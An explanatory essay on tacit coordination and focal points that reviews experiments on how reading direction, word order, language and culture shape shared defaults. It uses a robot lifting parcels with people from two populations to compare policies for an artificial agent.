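# Cultural differences in coordination defaults, and whose defaults an agent should follow

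## Coordinating without talking, and what a default is

A coordination problem arises when people do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination of choices would work. Drivers who meet on a narrow road face one, and so do friends who lose each other in a crowd. Talking solves the problem easily, but if they can't talk, each has to guess what the other will do while the other does the same.

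Economists and philosophers have studied this kind of guessing since the 1950s. People are rather good at it, because one option often stands out and each person expects the other to notice it. Which option stands out depends partly on where someone grew up, what they read and what they do for a living, so people who coordinate smoothly at home can fail with a stranger. The same problem arises when one of the two is an artificial agent (a robot or program that works alongside people), because somebody has to decide whose habits it should have.

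The simplest version is the pure coordination game, in which the players gain only if their choices match and every match is worth the same. Abitbol (2009), in *An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination*, sets it out in a table like this one, where the first number in each cell is the payoff to player X and the second the payoff to player Y:

| | Y picks left | Y picks right |
|---|---|---|
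| **X picks left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **X picks right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching cells are Nash equilibria, which means that neither player could gain by changing their own choice alone. (There is also a third equilibrium, in which each player tosses a fair coin. It produces a match half the time.)

Nothing in the payoffs favours one matching cell over the other. Suppose X believes that Y will pick left with probability q. Picking left then earns X an average of q, and picking right earns 1 − q, so X should pick left if q is above one half. But the table doesn't give q. Y's choice depends on what Y believes about X, which depends on what X seems likely to believe about Y, and so on without end. Swapping the words "left" and "right" everywhere also leaves the table unchanged, so any argument from the payoffs for left is an equally good argument for right. Players who look only at payoffs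 can do no better than toss coins. With n options instead of two, they match one time in n.

### Focal points

Real people do much better than that. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), begins with a man who loses his wife in a department store. The man cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go. But he can think of a place so obvious that each of them is sure the other finds it obvious too. Schelling calls such a place a focal point, the option that players converge on because each expects the other to notice it. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis brought the word "salience" into the discussion, meaning the property of standing out from the other options.

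Schelling tried a set of puzzles on an admittedly unscientific sample. In one, each person had to name heads or tails and would win a prize if a partner named the same side. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. Fair coin tosses would almost never produce a split that lopsided. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, later put similar questions to 178 subjects in a proper experiment, and 87% chose heads.

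Players are unlikely to choose heads because they like it better than tails. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, suggest that players may follow the order used in speech, where "heads and tails" is more common than "tails and heads". They call this a label-based focal point because it depends on the names of the options, and they contrast it with payoff-based focal points, such as an equal split of a sum of money. In a pure coordination game the payoffs are all alike, so players can use only labels, in a broad sense that includes position, colour and order.

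The condition that every match be worth the same is important. Isoni and his co-authors describe an experiment by Crawford and colleagues in which players chose between options named X and Y. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X. When the researchers made one match pay $5.10 to the first player and $5 to the second, and the other match the reverse, the share choosing X dropped to 52%, and the chance that two random players would match fell from 64% to 38%. The label held up better in Schelling's earlier informal questionnaires. With heads worth $3 to one player and $2 to the other, 16 of 22 people on the favoured side and 15 of 22 on the other still chose heads. Labels can therefore help people coordinate despite a conflict of interest, but not reliably.

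*How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* explains that in Lewis's coordination problems, people strongly prefer any match to any mismatch and are close to indifferent among the matches. After the ten-cent result, relying on near-indifference looks risky, and the cases that matter below are ones where neither party cares at all which option wins.

Schelling wrote that an option's salience "depends on time and place and who the people are." People lost on a round plain might walk to the middle to find each other. On a plain with an irregular outline, he thought, only someone versed in mathematics would expect to meet a partner at the centre of gravity. For coordination, mathematicians behave like a culture, so "population" here means any group of people who share a default, whether a country, a language community, a city or a profession. A default is the option that members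 of a population tend to choose when the payoffs don't settle the choice.

### Three kinds of salience

Mehta and colleagues distinguished three ways to get from a label to a choice, and a shared culture helps at a different step in each.

An option has primary salience for someone if they pick it when they have no reason to pick any option over another. The picker isn't thinking about a partner, but two pickers can still match more often than chance if the same things tend to come to mind for both. Mehta and colleagues expected this of people with common experiences and cultural backgrounds. Here, culture affects which options people notice before they start to reason about the choice.

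With secondary salience, the player considers which option other people would pick unthinkingly and chooses it, even if her own first thought was different. Culture therefore also affects her choice through her beliefs about how common each pick is in the population. Abitbol points out that these beliefs help only if both players share them. Two strangers may each correctly predict what their own neighbours would pick and still fail to coordinate, because their predictions are about different populations.

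A player using Schelling salience looks for a rule of selection that would tend to produce a match if both players followed it, rather than forecasting what anyone would pick without thinking. Schelling's maps illustrate the difference. Houses may catch the eye more than anything else on a map, but if there are three houses and one crossroads, a player who notices the problem will go to the crossroads, because a rule such as "go to the only one of its kind" picks out a single place. He also tried a map with a single house and many crossroads. The eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads went to four different ones.

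Culture also affects this third route, though less directly. Players need to arrive at the same rule and describe the options in the same terms, since an option is unique only under some description. Abitbol cites a later paper by Sugden that compares these common descriptions to a shared language, built from whatever culture, experience or psychology the players share.

To find out which routes people use, Mehta and colleagues told some subjects just to pick an answer and others to try to match a partner. The pickers matched more often than chance, so primary salience exists. The subjects trying to match did better still, so people add something to their first thought when they have a reason to. We can't tell from this comparison whether they add a forecast or a rule. The difference matters for mixed pairs, because a rule like "choose the unique one" might well work better across cultures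 than a forecast about one's neighbours.

If all three routes depend on shared background, culturally mixed groups should match less often. Abitbol tested this with 199 members of an online community from 45 countries. In his preliminary report, 69% chose heads on the coin question, a smaller share than in the older samples, but he found no significant difference between cultures on that question. This is weak evidence either way, because his subjects all read English and had joined the same website.

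### Habits and conventions

A default may be just a habit of attention, such as looking to one side first, or it may be a convention, which is a regular choice that people keep to because they expect others to keep to it.

The standard account of conventions comes from Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes it as still arguably the received view in philosophy. On this account, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group. Greetings are the usual example. Some groups shake hands, some bow, some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works as long as the group settles on one. Lewis's definition requires, among other things, that everyone prefer that everyone keep to the regularity, provided that at least all but one do. It also requires an alternative regularity that everyone would prefer to keep to under the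 same condition. Many regularities don't meet these requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we all eat, sleep and breathe, and these are not conventions.

A simple way to tell a habit from a convention is to imagine telling someone that everybody else has switched. A driver who learns that the whole country now uses the other side of the road will change sides at once. Someone who always takes the left-hand jar from the kitchen shelf will keep taking it, because that habit never depended on what other people did.

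The choice of heads mixes convention and habit. Schelling attributed its success to "some kind of conventional priority", like that of the order A, B, C but much weaker. English speakers do share a custom of saying "heads" before "tails". But someone playing the coin game for the first time has no custom of playing it to follow, so she borrows a habit from speech. If she played many rounds with the same partner and they kept winning with heads, their past success would give both of them a reason to stay with it. Lewis thought that precedent works this way, as a kind of salience. The habit would then have become a convention, if only between the two of them.

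Someone who follows a convention expects an agent to follow it too, will treat a departure as a mistake, and can probably state the convention if asked. Someone with a habit of attention may expect nothing in particular from the agent and may not know she has the habit, so the agent would have to learn it by watching her or from data about people like her.

### Match rates

The match rate is the probability that two players choose the same option. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of a population that choose each option. If two members meet at random and choose independently, both choose option i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. Adding up over the options gives

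match rate within a population = Σ pᵢ²

Even when a large majority chooses the same option, the match rate is often lower than people expect, because a pair fails if only one of its members dissents. When 87% choose heads, the match rate is 0.87² + 0.13², or about 0.77. Schelling's 36 out of 42 gives about 0.76. Crawford's 76% for option X gives the 64% that Isoni and colleagues report.

Now let the second player come from another population, whose members choose the options with shares q₁, q₂ and so on. The formula becomes

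match rate across two populations = Σ pᵢqᵢ

With two options, if p and q are the shares of the two populations that choose left, the match rate is ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½). Two players from the same population match at least half the time, because the product is then a square. Players from different populations match less than half the time exactly when their majorities favour opposite sides, and a strong default is then worse than none. The formula assumes that people choose as they would at home, without adjusting for a foreign partner.

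### The two parcels

To compare what an agent might do, suppose a robot and a person stand side by side in front of two identical parcels, one on the left and one on the right. Each parcel is too heavy for either of them to lift alone, so both must reach for the same one. They reach at the same moment, without speaking or signalling, and neither cares which parcel goes first.

The robot works with people from two populations, 70% from A and 30% from B. In population A, 80% of people reach for the left parcel, compared with 30% in population B. All of these numbers are made up.

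If two people did the job without the robot, their match rates would be:

| Pair | Calculation | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.68 |
| Both from B | 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.58 |
| One from each | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 | 0.38 |

The mixed pair would match more often, with probability 0.50, if each person tossed a coin instead of following their instincts. Two people drawn at random from the whole pool, 70% of which is from A, would match with probability 0.545 by following their defaults. So defaults that work fairly well within each population help very little when the populations mix.

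The robot's designers can choose from three broad policies instead of having it imitate a random member of either population. The robot could follow one population's defaults, reaching for the side that population favours whoever its partner is. It could adapt to each partner, estimating which side that person will choose and reaching for the same one. Or it could use a culture-neutral rule, one that gives the same answer whatever defaults the players grew up with, such as taking the parcel with the lower printed number once both players know the rule.

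## Reading direction and choices among positions

In the parcels example, most people in population A reach left and most people in population B reach right. If two real populations differed like this, reading direction would be an obvious possible explanation. English and Italian are read from left to right, and Arabic and Hebrew from right to left. Readers practise one direction for years, and the habit might carry over to rows of things that aren't text.

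### From scanning to choosing

Suppose a woman has to take one object from a row. She looks along the row in the direction she usually reads and takes the first object that will do. If all the objects are equally good, she takes the one at the end where she started. She needn't prefer the left or the right for this to happen, and she may not know that she has the habit.

Many experiments on reading and space ask people to mark the middle of a line. Only one answer is correct, so a reading habit can show up only as a small error. *Choosing sides* (2004) describes a test that is closer to a free choice. Subjects mark off a third or a quarter of a line, and can correctly measure from either end. When nobody told them which end to use, the side they chose correlated with their main reading language but not with their writing hand, and they were about as accurate on the other side, so comfort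 and skill don't explain the choice. The paper concludes that people use the "earliest legitimate point", and that their reading direction determines which point comes earliest.

The line task is like the parcels in that both offer two equally good options that differ only in position. But the people marking lines had no partner to match, so their choices are evidence of primary salience but not of what these readers would expect of each other.

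Students choosing what to study also tend to start on the side where they start reading. In one experiment, 27 native Arabic readers at a university in Oman saw three Arabic words in a row on a screen, labelled easy, moderate and difficult. They had 15 seconds to click on words and see the English translations. They most often clicked the right-hand word first, whether it was easy or difficult. When 24 native English readers in the United States did the same task with Spanish vocabulary, they mostly started on the left, although some started on the right when the easy word was there.

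Omani and American students differ in many ways besides their script, so the researchers also tried to change the scanning direction within one population. They randomly assigned 87 English readers to see either normal text or text with every line rotated 180 degrees, so that each word began on the right. With normal text, students chose the left-hand word first 67% of the time and the right-hand word 15% of the time. With upside-down text, they still chose the left-hand word more often, but only by 44% to 33%. This is better evidence that scanning affects the choice than any comparison between countries. The size of the shift is harder to interpret, because the researchers had also told the upside-down group to start reading at the top right corner of the screen.

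Memory follows reading direction too. The Psychonomic Society's *First-case scenario* describes experiments by Bettinsoli, Maass and Suitner, who asked people to memorise where pictures stood in an array. Italian speakers looked first and longest at the left-hand column and remembered it best, while Arabic speakers remembered the right-hand column best. The researchers had no eye-tracking data for the Arabic speakers, so that they started scanning on the right is only inferred from what they remembered. The Society also warns that the arrays were about the size of a book page or a poster, and that the habit may not extend to spaces people move around in. Two heavy parcels on a warehouse floor fall between these scales, so it is unclear whether the habit applies to them.

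### Small numbers on the left

Psychologists have collected far more data on a less direct sign of reading habits, the association of numbers with left and right. In 1993, Dehaene, Bossini and Giraux asked people to press one key for odd numbers and another for even. People responded faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right, as if they pictured the numbers on a line running from left to right. If reading creates that line, the line should run the other way for people who read from right to left.

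The evidence on this is mixed. In *It Does Exist!*, Zohar-Shai, Tzelgov and colleagues cite two studies that found the reversed link in native Arabic speakers. Earlier studies of Hebrew speakers, using the odd-or-even task, had found no link in either direction. Hebrew speakers read words from right to left but numbers from left to right. But Zohar-Shai and colleagues suspected that a second effect was hiding the link. People tend to respond faster to even numbers with the right hand and to odd numbers with the left, and this may be especially strong in Hebrew, where the word for "odd" literally means "not even".

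Participants do this task twice, with the keys swapped the second time. When 32 Hebrew speakers did both versions in one session, the researchers found no significant link between size and side. They then tested 19 new participants with a week between the versions and another 24 with a day between them. Both groups showed a link, which ran from left to right, as it does for readers of European languages.

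This shows that we can't assume someone who reads Hebrew will prefer the right. It doesn't refute the idea that reading direction matters, because the participants read numbers from left to right and had plenty of experience with English. The researchers also consider the possibility of an inborn tendency to place small numbers on the left.

*Cultural factors weaken but do not reverse left-to-right spatial biases* (Lopiccolo and Chang, 2021) tested a sharper contrast between scripts by comparing English readers in the United States with Arabic readers in Jordan, where numerals also run from right to left. Participants saw two clouds of dots and pressed the key on the side with fewer dots. When both clouds were small, the 48 English readers were about 28 milliseconds faster with the left hand. With large clouds, the advantage shifted about 62 milliseconds towards the right hand. The 21 people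 who read only Arabic showed no significant bias in either direction. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest reversal, but it gives no support for a strong one.

The instructions also mattered. When Lopiccolo and Chang asked for the side with more dots instead of fewer, the English readers' pattern reversed, and they were faster with the right hand for small clouds. People seem to line things up from whichever end the task makes the beginning. A person's "first" position may therefore depend on how someone words the request, even if her script stays the same.

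These number effects are all differences of some tens of milliseconds in how fast each hand gives the correct answer. They are evidence about how people picture quantities, but someone who is slightly faster with the left hand may still choose the parcel on the right.

### People who read in both directions

Many people who grew up with Arabic or Hebrew also read English, often every day. Lopiccolo and Chang tested 31 such people in Jordan and 50 in the United States to see whether the scripts they knew or where they lived mattered more. Both groups leaned the same way as the English readers, though less strongly. In the task with fewer dots, the lean was statistically significant only for the group in the United States, but the two groups didn't differ significantly. Dehaene and his co-authors had found something similar among Iranians in France. As a group they showed no link between numbers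 and sides, but those who had lived in France longer tended to show a stronger left-to-right link.

*Native reading direction influences lateral biases in the perception of shape* (Smith, Szelest et al., 2014) reports a visual search experiment in which people looked for the odd one out among 16 shaded balls. The 58 left-to-right readers did best when the light seemed to come from the upper left. The 31 right-to-left readers, all bilinguals living in Canada, didn't share this bias, and they beat the left-to-right readers when the light came from the upper right. The right-to-left readers were also ten years older on average and used newer equipment, so age or equipment could also explain the difference.

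Smith and colleagues also review an experiment by Rinaldi and others that did find a reversal in one task. Italians who read only Italian placed the middle of a line too far left, and Israelis who read only Hebrew placed it too far right. In a second task, crossing out stars, the Italians missed more stars on the right. The Hebrew readers missed more on the left, but the difference was not significant, and bilinguals missed about as many on each side. Other studies in the review found no effect of scanning habits.

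Smith and colleagues propose that reading direction changes the strength of an existing bias. Most people pay slightly more attention to the left, probably because the right half of the brain dominates spatial processing. Reading from left to right strengthens this bias, while reading from right to left weakens it. If so, many right-to-left readers should have a weak bias or none, which fits most of the results above. Two populations with opposite scripts would then not necessarily have opposite defaults, because one might clearly favor the left while the other has almost no preference.

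However, reading in two directions doesn't simply cancel out a person's directional preference. In *Directional tendencies of Hebrew, Japanese, and English readers*, Nachson and Hatta asked Japanese readers, whose reading habits were inconsistent, to reproduce rows of 12 items. They expected the direction of copying to be inconsistent too, but the data only partly supported this. We therefore can't predict which direction someone will use for a row of objects just from knowing that she reads in two directions.

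### Choosing a square with a partner

The people in these experiments did not have to match anyone else's choice. *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination* (Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein, 2010) repeats one of Schelling's coordination puzzles with people who write from right to left. Each person marks one square of a four-by-four grid, and they win if they all mark the same square. In Schelling's sample, 24 of 41 people chose the upper-left corner, and most of the others chose squares on the diagonal that runs down from it. Of the 81 first-year students in the 2010 study, 40 chose the upper-left corner and 32 chose the upper-right.

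Zuckerman and colleagues suggest that writing direction made a second corner popular, which is what we'd expect if some students started from the right. But the upper left was still the most popular choice. Two students from this class would match about 40% of the time. A student from the class and a member of Schelling's sample would match between 29% and 36% of the time, depending on where the remaining people put their marks. The upper left is still the best choice for anyone paired with a random member of either group.

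### The "Assign Circles" experiment

*Collectivism-individualism* (Mizrahi, Laufer and Zuckerman, 2020) is the most detailed comparison of how two populations coordinate on positions. Its participants were 93 students at Ariel University in Israel and 95 at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Each student saw a board with two squares and one or more circles, and assigned every circle to one of the squares. A pair scored a point only if both players assigned all the circles the same way. Each student played 14 boards without feedback and earned bonus points towards a course grade. Ten of the boards came from an earlier experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, and a computer generated the other four at random for each player.

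Players could use three rules to find an answer:

- Closeness: assign each circle to the nearest square.
- Accession: treat circles that lie close together as a group, and assign the whole group to the nearest square.
- Equality: give both squares the same number of circles.

These rules don't mention left or right, and on some boards they agree. Mizrahi and colleagues counted how often each player followed a rule when the board allowed it. A player who followed closeness on five of the eight boards where it applied got a rate of 0.63. They then used a clustering method to sort the players of each country into types with similar rates:

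| Type of player | Share of Israeli students | Share of Chinese students | Average score, Israeli | Average score, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear rule, low scores | 12.9% | 16.8% | 0.225 | 0.240 |
| Mostly closeness, high scores | 27.9% | 47.3% | 0.579 | 0.574 |
| Mostly equality, high scores | 36.5% | 35.9% | 0.619 | 0.582 |
| Leaning to closeness, medium scores | 11.9% | none | 0.397 | none |
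| Leaning to equality, medium scores | 10.8% | none | 0.444 | none |

The scores measure how well a player would do with everyone else in the same group. For player i in a group of N players and a set of t boards,

score of i = (number of matches between i and each other player, over all boards) / ((N − 1) × t)

A group's average score is then the match rate among its members. Only the ten fixed boards count towards it, because the random boards differed between players.

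Over these ten boards, the Israeli students averaged 0.5207 and the Chinese students 0.5204. Mizrahi and colleagues nevertheless describe the Chinese students as better coordinators, because they averaged higher on seven of the ten. They connect this with the Chinese group's smaller number of player types and with the idea that China is more collectivist than Israel. But the Israeli students made up the difference on the other three boards, mainly on game 7, where they averaged 0.741 and the Chinese students 0.494. Without game 7, the Israeli average would be about 0.50 and the Chinese average about 0.52. This pattern doesn't fit very well with the idea that one culture is better at coordination in general.

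Knowing a player's nationality also added little to predictions based on the player's own habits. A statistical model that predicted scores from the three rule rates explained 89.8% of the variation in the data used to fit it, and adding the player's country raised this to 90.3%. The average prediction error fell from about 0.039 to 0.033, a small improvement compared with what the rule rates had already achieved.

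### Did the Israeli students favour the right?

Game 7 is the most important board for reading direction because it is fully symmetric and none of the three rules picks out an answer, so players have little but position to go on. Mizrahi and colleagues put chance at about one half, as it would be with two possible answers. On that basis, the Chinese students' average of 0.494 means they split almost exactly in half. The Israeli students' average of 0.741 means about 85% of them gave the same answer, since 0.85² + 0.15² is about 0.745.

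Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that Israelis tend to favour the right, but they don't report which side most of the students chose in game 7. The match rate of 0.741 doesn't show this either, because it would be the same whether 85% chose the right or 85% chose the left. To support their suggestion, they cite the article by Zuckerman and colleagues, in which the upper-left corner beat the upper-right by 40 to 32. That result favours the left, and it is much too weak to account for the match rate in game 7. If the Israeli students had divided between two sides in those proportions, their match rate would have been about 0.51.

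The Chinese results are also hard to explain by reading direction alone. Most Chinese text in mainland China now runs from left to right. If reading direction were enough to create a default, these students should have tended to choose the left, but they had no shared default.

Mizrahi and colleagues found significant differences between the groups on every board except one, but their test assumes that scores are independent. They aren't, because a player's score depends on what everyone else in the group chose. Suppose a board has two answers, and 60 of 95 students in one group and 59 of 93 in another choose left, which is about 63% in both cases. Everyone who chose left gets 59/94, or 0.628, in the larger group and 58/92, or 0.630, in the smaller one. The test treats these as different values, so it would show a highly significant difference between two groups that behave alike.

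The gap in game 7 is too large to be an artefact of this kind. Shares of 85% and 50% in groups of this size are about five standard errors apart, so if the students chose independently, luck in sampling is unlikely to explain why the Israeli students agreed more. But the cause may not be their script, because the experiment includes only one university in each country and the two groups differed in far more than script. Handedness probably isn't the reason, since 89% of the Israeli students and 93% of the Chinese students were right-handed, but local habits could be.

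Zuckerman and colleagues found such a habit by accident. They asked 14 computer science graduate students to choose one of several piles of money on a grid, and to match the choice of a partner from the same class. Many chose a pile in line with the starting square even when another pile was fewer steps away. The students worked in robotics, where turning a robot is best avoided, and they knew that their partners did too. If a single class can have its own default about positions, we can infer little about two countries from a difference between two universities, and even less about two scripts.

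### A bias or a shared expectation

Even if we knew that 85% of the Israeli students chose the right-hand side, we wouldn't know whether they shared a habit of attention or expected each other to choose that side. All the participants knew that everyone else came from their own university, so either explanation would produce the same high match rate.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating Mehta and her co-authors' comparison of picking with matching on this symmetric board, and by giving some of the matchers a foreign partner. If the agreement comes from a habit of attention, it should be just as strong among people who are only picking. If it comes from a shared expectation, it should be stronger among people trying to match someone from home, and it should weaken or change sides when the partner is foreign. But Mizrahi and colleagues tested only people who were trying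 to match, and paired no one across the two countries.

The answer would matter to an agent too. Someone who chose a side because she expected her partner to choose it may switch once she realises that her partner is a robot, while someone who chose it out of habit would probably keep choosing it.

The parcels example assumes that only 30% of population B reach left, a clear reversal of population A's 80%. The evidence on reading direction suggests real right-to-left readers would often be closer to an even split. Suppose 56% of B reached left, the same proportion as among the students who chose an upper corner of the grid. A mixed pair would then match with probability 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.44, or about 0.54, instead of 0.38. In that case the robot should reach left with everyone, and knowing which script its partner reads would not help it.

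## Numbers, coin sides, meeting places and dates

Reading habits affect which end of a row of objects people start from. In many other coordination problems, players have to name a word, a number, a city or an hour, so they rely on their language and on what they think their partner knows.

### Common words

People recognise and recall a word more easily if they meet it often. Sontuoso and Bhatia (2021), in *A notion of prominence for games with natural-language labels*, used this to predict people's choices in pure coordination games. They looked up how often words appear in books published after 2000 in Google's digitised collection, then showed people three words at a time. Two partners who chose the same word earned 10 pence each.

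In the first experiment, 91 people in the United States chose from lists of three countries, such as Spain, Angola and Norway, or three ingredients. They chose the most common word 45% of the time, the next most common 39% and the rarest 15%. Two of these players would match about half the time, compared with a third if they chose at random. They also favored the word at the top of the list, choosing it 55% of the time when it was the most common and 45% when it wasn't.

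Sontuoso and Bhatia then gave the country names to 160 new people and varied the task. Some tried to match a partner, some just picked a word, and others played hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins if the words match and the hider wins if they don't.

| The player's aim | Most common word | Middle word | Rarest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a partner | 46% | 48% | 6% |
| Pick any word | 48% | 38% | 13% |
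| Seek | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| Hide | 37% | 33% | 30% |

The people trying to match chose the most common word no more often than the pickers did. They differed mainly in avoiding the rarest one. Hiders spread their choices almost evenly, which suggests they knew a common word would be easy to guess. Familiar words seem to come to mind first, and players then choose or avoid them depending on their goal.

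Americans and Britons read different books, so they should find different words familiar. For the third experiment, Sontuoso and Bhatia chose words that the two countries use to different degrees. They scored each word by comparing its share of use in one country with its share in the other, so the most American word in each set was also the least British. Among paprika, curry and chili, for example, chili was the most American and curry the most British. Forty residents of each country played ten rounds.

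Taking both countries together, 41% of choices went to the word with the highest score in the player's own country. Sontuoso and Bhatia count this as support for their theory, but it comes almost entirely from the Americans, who chose the most American word 47% of the time and the most British one 22.5% of the time. The Britons chose the most British word 35% of the time and the most American one 39%. As with reading direction, one population had a clear default and the other had almost none. (Some of the Britons knew that their partner lived in the United States, which may have pulled them towards American words.)

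Sontuoso and Bhatia also told some players that their partner lived in the UK, told others that the partner lived in the US, and told the rest nothing. Players relied most on their own country's vocabulary when they knew their partner lived there too, and less when they knew the partner lived in the other country. In simulated pairings, players who knew their partner was from their own country matched 10 to 20 percentage points more often than chance, and did better than players with a foreign partner.

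The 80 people were split by country and by information into groups of only about 13, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, it means the formula for match rates across two populations can be wrong when players know whom they are facing.

### Heads, tails and the order of the question

Isoni and his co-authors suggested that people choose heads because English speakers say "heads or tails". If that's right, the choice should depend on the language. Spanish (*cara o cruz*) and German (*Kopf oder Zahl*) also put heads first, but French puts tails first (*pile ou face*), so French speakers should lean towards tails. No coordination experiment seems to have tested this.

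Within English, there is evidence that word order affects which side of a coin people name first. *Heads or Tails?* (Bar-Hillel and Peer, 2014) examined how people imagine a series of coin tosses. In several existing data sets, about 80% of people began with heads. The researchers first attributed this to the usual phrase, "heads or tails", but then found that they could reverse the preference by mentioning tails first in the instructions.

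The New Republic's *The Science of Explaining Heads or Tails* describes an experiment with 248 people, in which 87% started with heads when the instructions mentioned heads first, and 69% started with tails when the instructions mentioned tails first. When the researchers described an imaginary coin with a purple side and an orange side, for which English has no customary order, between 80% and 92% of people began with whichever colour was mentioned first. When the instructions named neither side of an ordinary coin, 82% chose heads, presumably because they supplied the familiar phrase "heads or tails" themselves.

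So custom and wording both affect the choice, and wording can outweigh custom. If half the participants saw heads first and half saw tails first, about 59% would choose heads, midway between 87% and 31%. Two people who received the question in opposite orders, perhaps because a translator followed the custom of each language, would match with probability 0.87 × 0.31 + 0.13 × 0.69, or about 0.36. That is close to the 0.38 for a mixed pair reaching for the parcels, even though these two people could come from the same town.

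These participants were predicting coin tosses, and none of them had a partner to match. Someone who did might ignore the order on the page if she suspected that her partner saw a different one. But whoever writes the question can easily create a default by accident. An experimenter comparing French and English speakers would have to vary the order in both languages to separate habit from wording.

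### Seven and blue

In 1971, the psychologist William Simon reported that when he asked American students for a number from zero to nine, more than 30% chose seven. When he asked them to name a colour, more than 40% chose blue. According to *Is The "Blue Seven Phenomenon" Real?* (Spalding, 2025), Simon had surveyed about 490 college students and found the same two favourites the next year among 533 schoolchildren. Other researchers got similar results when they repeated the survey with a smaller group of male university students in Kenya in 1976 and in Australia in 1978.

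The largest of the non-Western surveys comes from Japan. Saito (1999) asked 586 undergraduates for their preferred number from zero to nine, and 22.5% chose seven. In her later review, *Comparative (Cross-cultural) Color Preference and Its Structure*, Saito lists the next most popular numbers as three (16%), five (13%) and one (12%). Students who chose seven often said it was lucky, and some used the phrase "lucky seven". One was more popular with men (16%, against 9% of women), and five was more popular with women (15%, against 10% of men).

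Seven isn't the most common answer in every Japanese survey, however. In another, 559 undergraduates gave a digit without special instructions, and they chose three most often, with five and seven also popular.

Even a clear favourite may do little for coordination when there are ten options. Based on the percentages in Saito's review, two of her students would choose the same number only 13% to 14% of the time, compared with 10% if everyone chose at random. The favourite would help more if one player knew about it, because someone who always said seven would match 22.5% of these students and more than 30% of Simon's.

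But people who are trying to match someone else's number choose differently from people who are just picking one. Spalding describes a 1976 survey of 237 college students. When the range was 0 to 9, almost one in three picked seven, but when it was 6 to 15, just over one in six did. Seven also became less popular when the wording hinted that it was an obvious answer. The researchers concluded that people wanted a number that would seem spontaneous. Among the digits, seven feels arbitrary because it isn't at an end or in the middle and has no simple relation to the others.

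Someone who has to match a stranger should look for the obvious number rather than a favourite. When Schelling, and later Mehta and her colleagues, asked people to match on any positive number, 40% chose one. It is the smallest positive number, so players can find it with a rule that doesn't depend on beliefs about lucky numbers. The comparison isn't exact because the questions allowed different ranges of numbers, but it's a good reason not to treat a table of favourite numbers as a table of focal points.

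Beliefs about lucky numbers have a more visible effect in Chinese-speaking places. In Mandarin and Cantonese, the word for four sounds much like the word for death, while eight sounds like a word associated with getting rich. Some buildings in Hong Kong have no fourth floor, and bidders pay a great deal for number plates with eights. A buyer who doesn't believe in luck may still pay extra for an eight because he expects the next buyer to want it. This resembles secondary salience, since he relies on what other people like.

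We can't infer from a price which number a player would name to match a partner, because an unlucky number can stand out as much as a lucky one. In Schelling's list of six numbers, 13 was one of the three that together drew 90% of the choices.

Blue has wider support than seven. Saito's review describes a survey in which 400 people from nine cultural groups, including Germans, South Africans, Papua New Guineans and Japanese, chose their favourites from 65 coloured chips. Vivid blue was the only colour that every group rated highly. But in a survey of students in Beirut, the Americans ranked red and blue highest and the Kuwaitis ranked them lowest. In Japan, one person in four put white among their top three colours, and later surveys found a strong liking for white in Seoul, Taipei, Tianjin and Jakarta. Some men in China disliked white because they associated it with emptiness and death.

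When Saito asked her students to name a colour, 33.5% said blue and between 26% and 28% said red (her two publications differ slightly). When she asked for their favourite colour, 37% said blue and only 11% said red. So red comes to mind for many people who don't prefer it. The first question is the relevant one for primary salience, and surveys of favourite colours would greatly understate how strong a candidate red is.

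### Players from 45 countries

All these surveys compare populations that answered separately. Abitbol studied how well people coordinate within an international group. He adapted nine of Schelling's puzzles into an online questionnaire and invited 556 members of the community around the TED Talks website, roughly 13 from each of 45 countries. Of these, 199 took part. Americans were the largest national group, at 8% of participants. When participants described their own culture, 24% said it was English-speaking, 14% Central European, 12% Latin American and 11% East Asian, with smaller groups from elsewhere.

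Abitbol had to change some of the questions. Schelling had asked people where they would meet a stranger in New York, which would favour people who know the city. Abitbol instead asked his participants to imagine that they were travelling around the world and had to meet their partner in a capital city.

| Question | Schelling | Mehta and colleagues | Abitbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails | Heads, 86% | Heads, 87% | Heads, 69% |
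| One of 7, 100, 13, 261, 99, 555 | 7, 100 or 13, 90% | – | 7, 100 or 13, 67% |
| One square of a four-by-four grid | Upper left, 59%; anywhere on its diagonal, 93% | – | Upper left, 18%; anywhere on its diagonal, 52% |
| Meeting place | Grand Central Station, a majority | London, 56% | London or Paris, 54% |
| Meeting time | Noon, nearly everyone | – | Noon, 30% |
| Any positive number | 1, 40% | 1, 40% | 7, 16%; 2, 14%; 1, 8% |
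| A sum of money | 1 million, 29% | – | 1 million, 26% |
| Splitting $100 into two piles | 50 and 50, 88% | – | 50 and 50, 83% |
| Meeting place on a map | The bridge, 88% | – | The bridge, 25% |

Abitbol's players still did better than chance, but on several questions they did much worse than the earlier groups. With 69% choosing heads, two players would match 57% of the time, compared with about 76% in Schelling's sample. The table overstates how well they did on the meeting place, because a player who chose London would not meet one who chose Paris. If the two cities drew equal shares, two players would meet in one of them only about 15% of the time.

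Agreement held up best on the two piles and the sum of money. Anyone who can divide by two can easily find an equal split, and a million is a round number in many languages, though not in all. Chinese and Japanese, for example, group large numbers in ten thousands, so a million is "a hundred ten-thousands". Support for the bridge, the upper-left square and noon fell by more than half.

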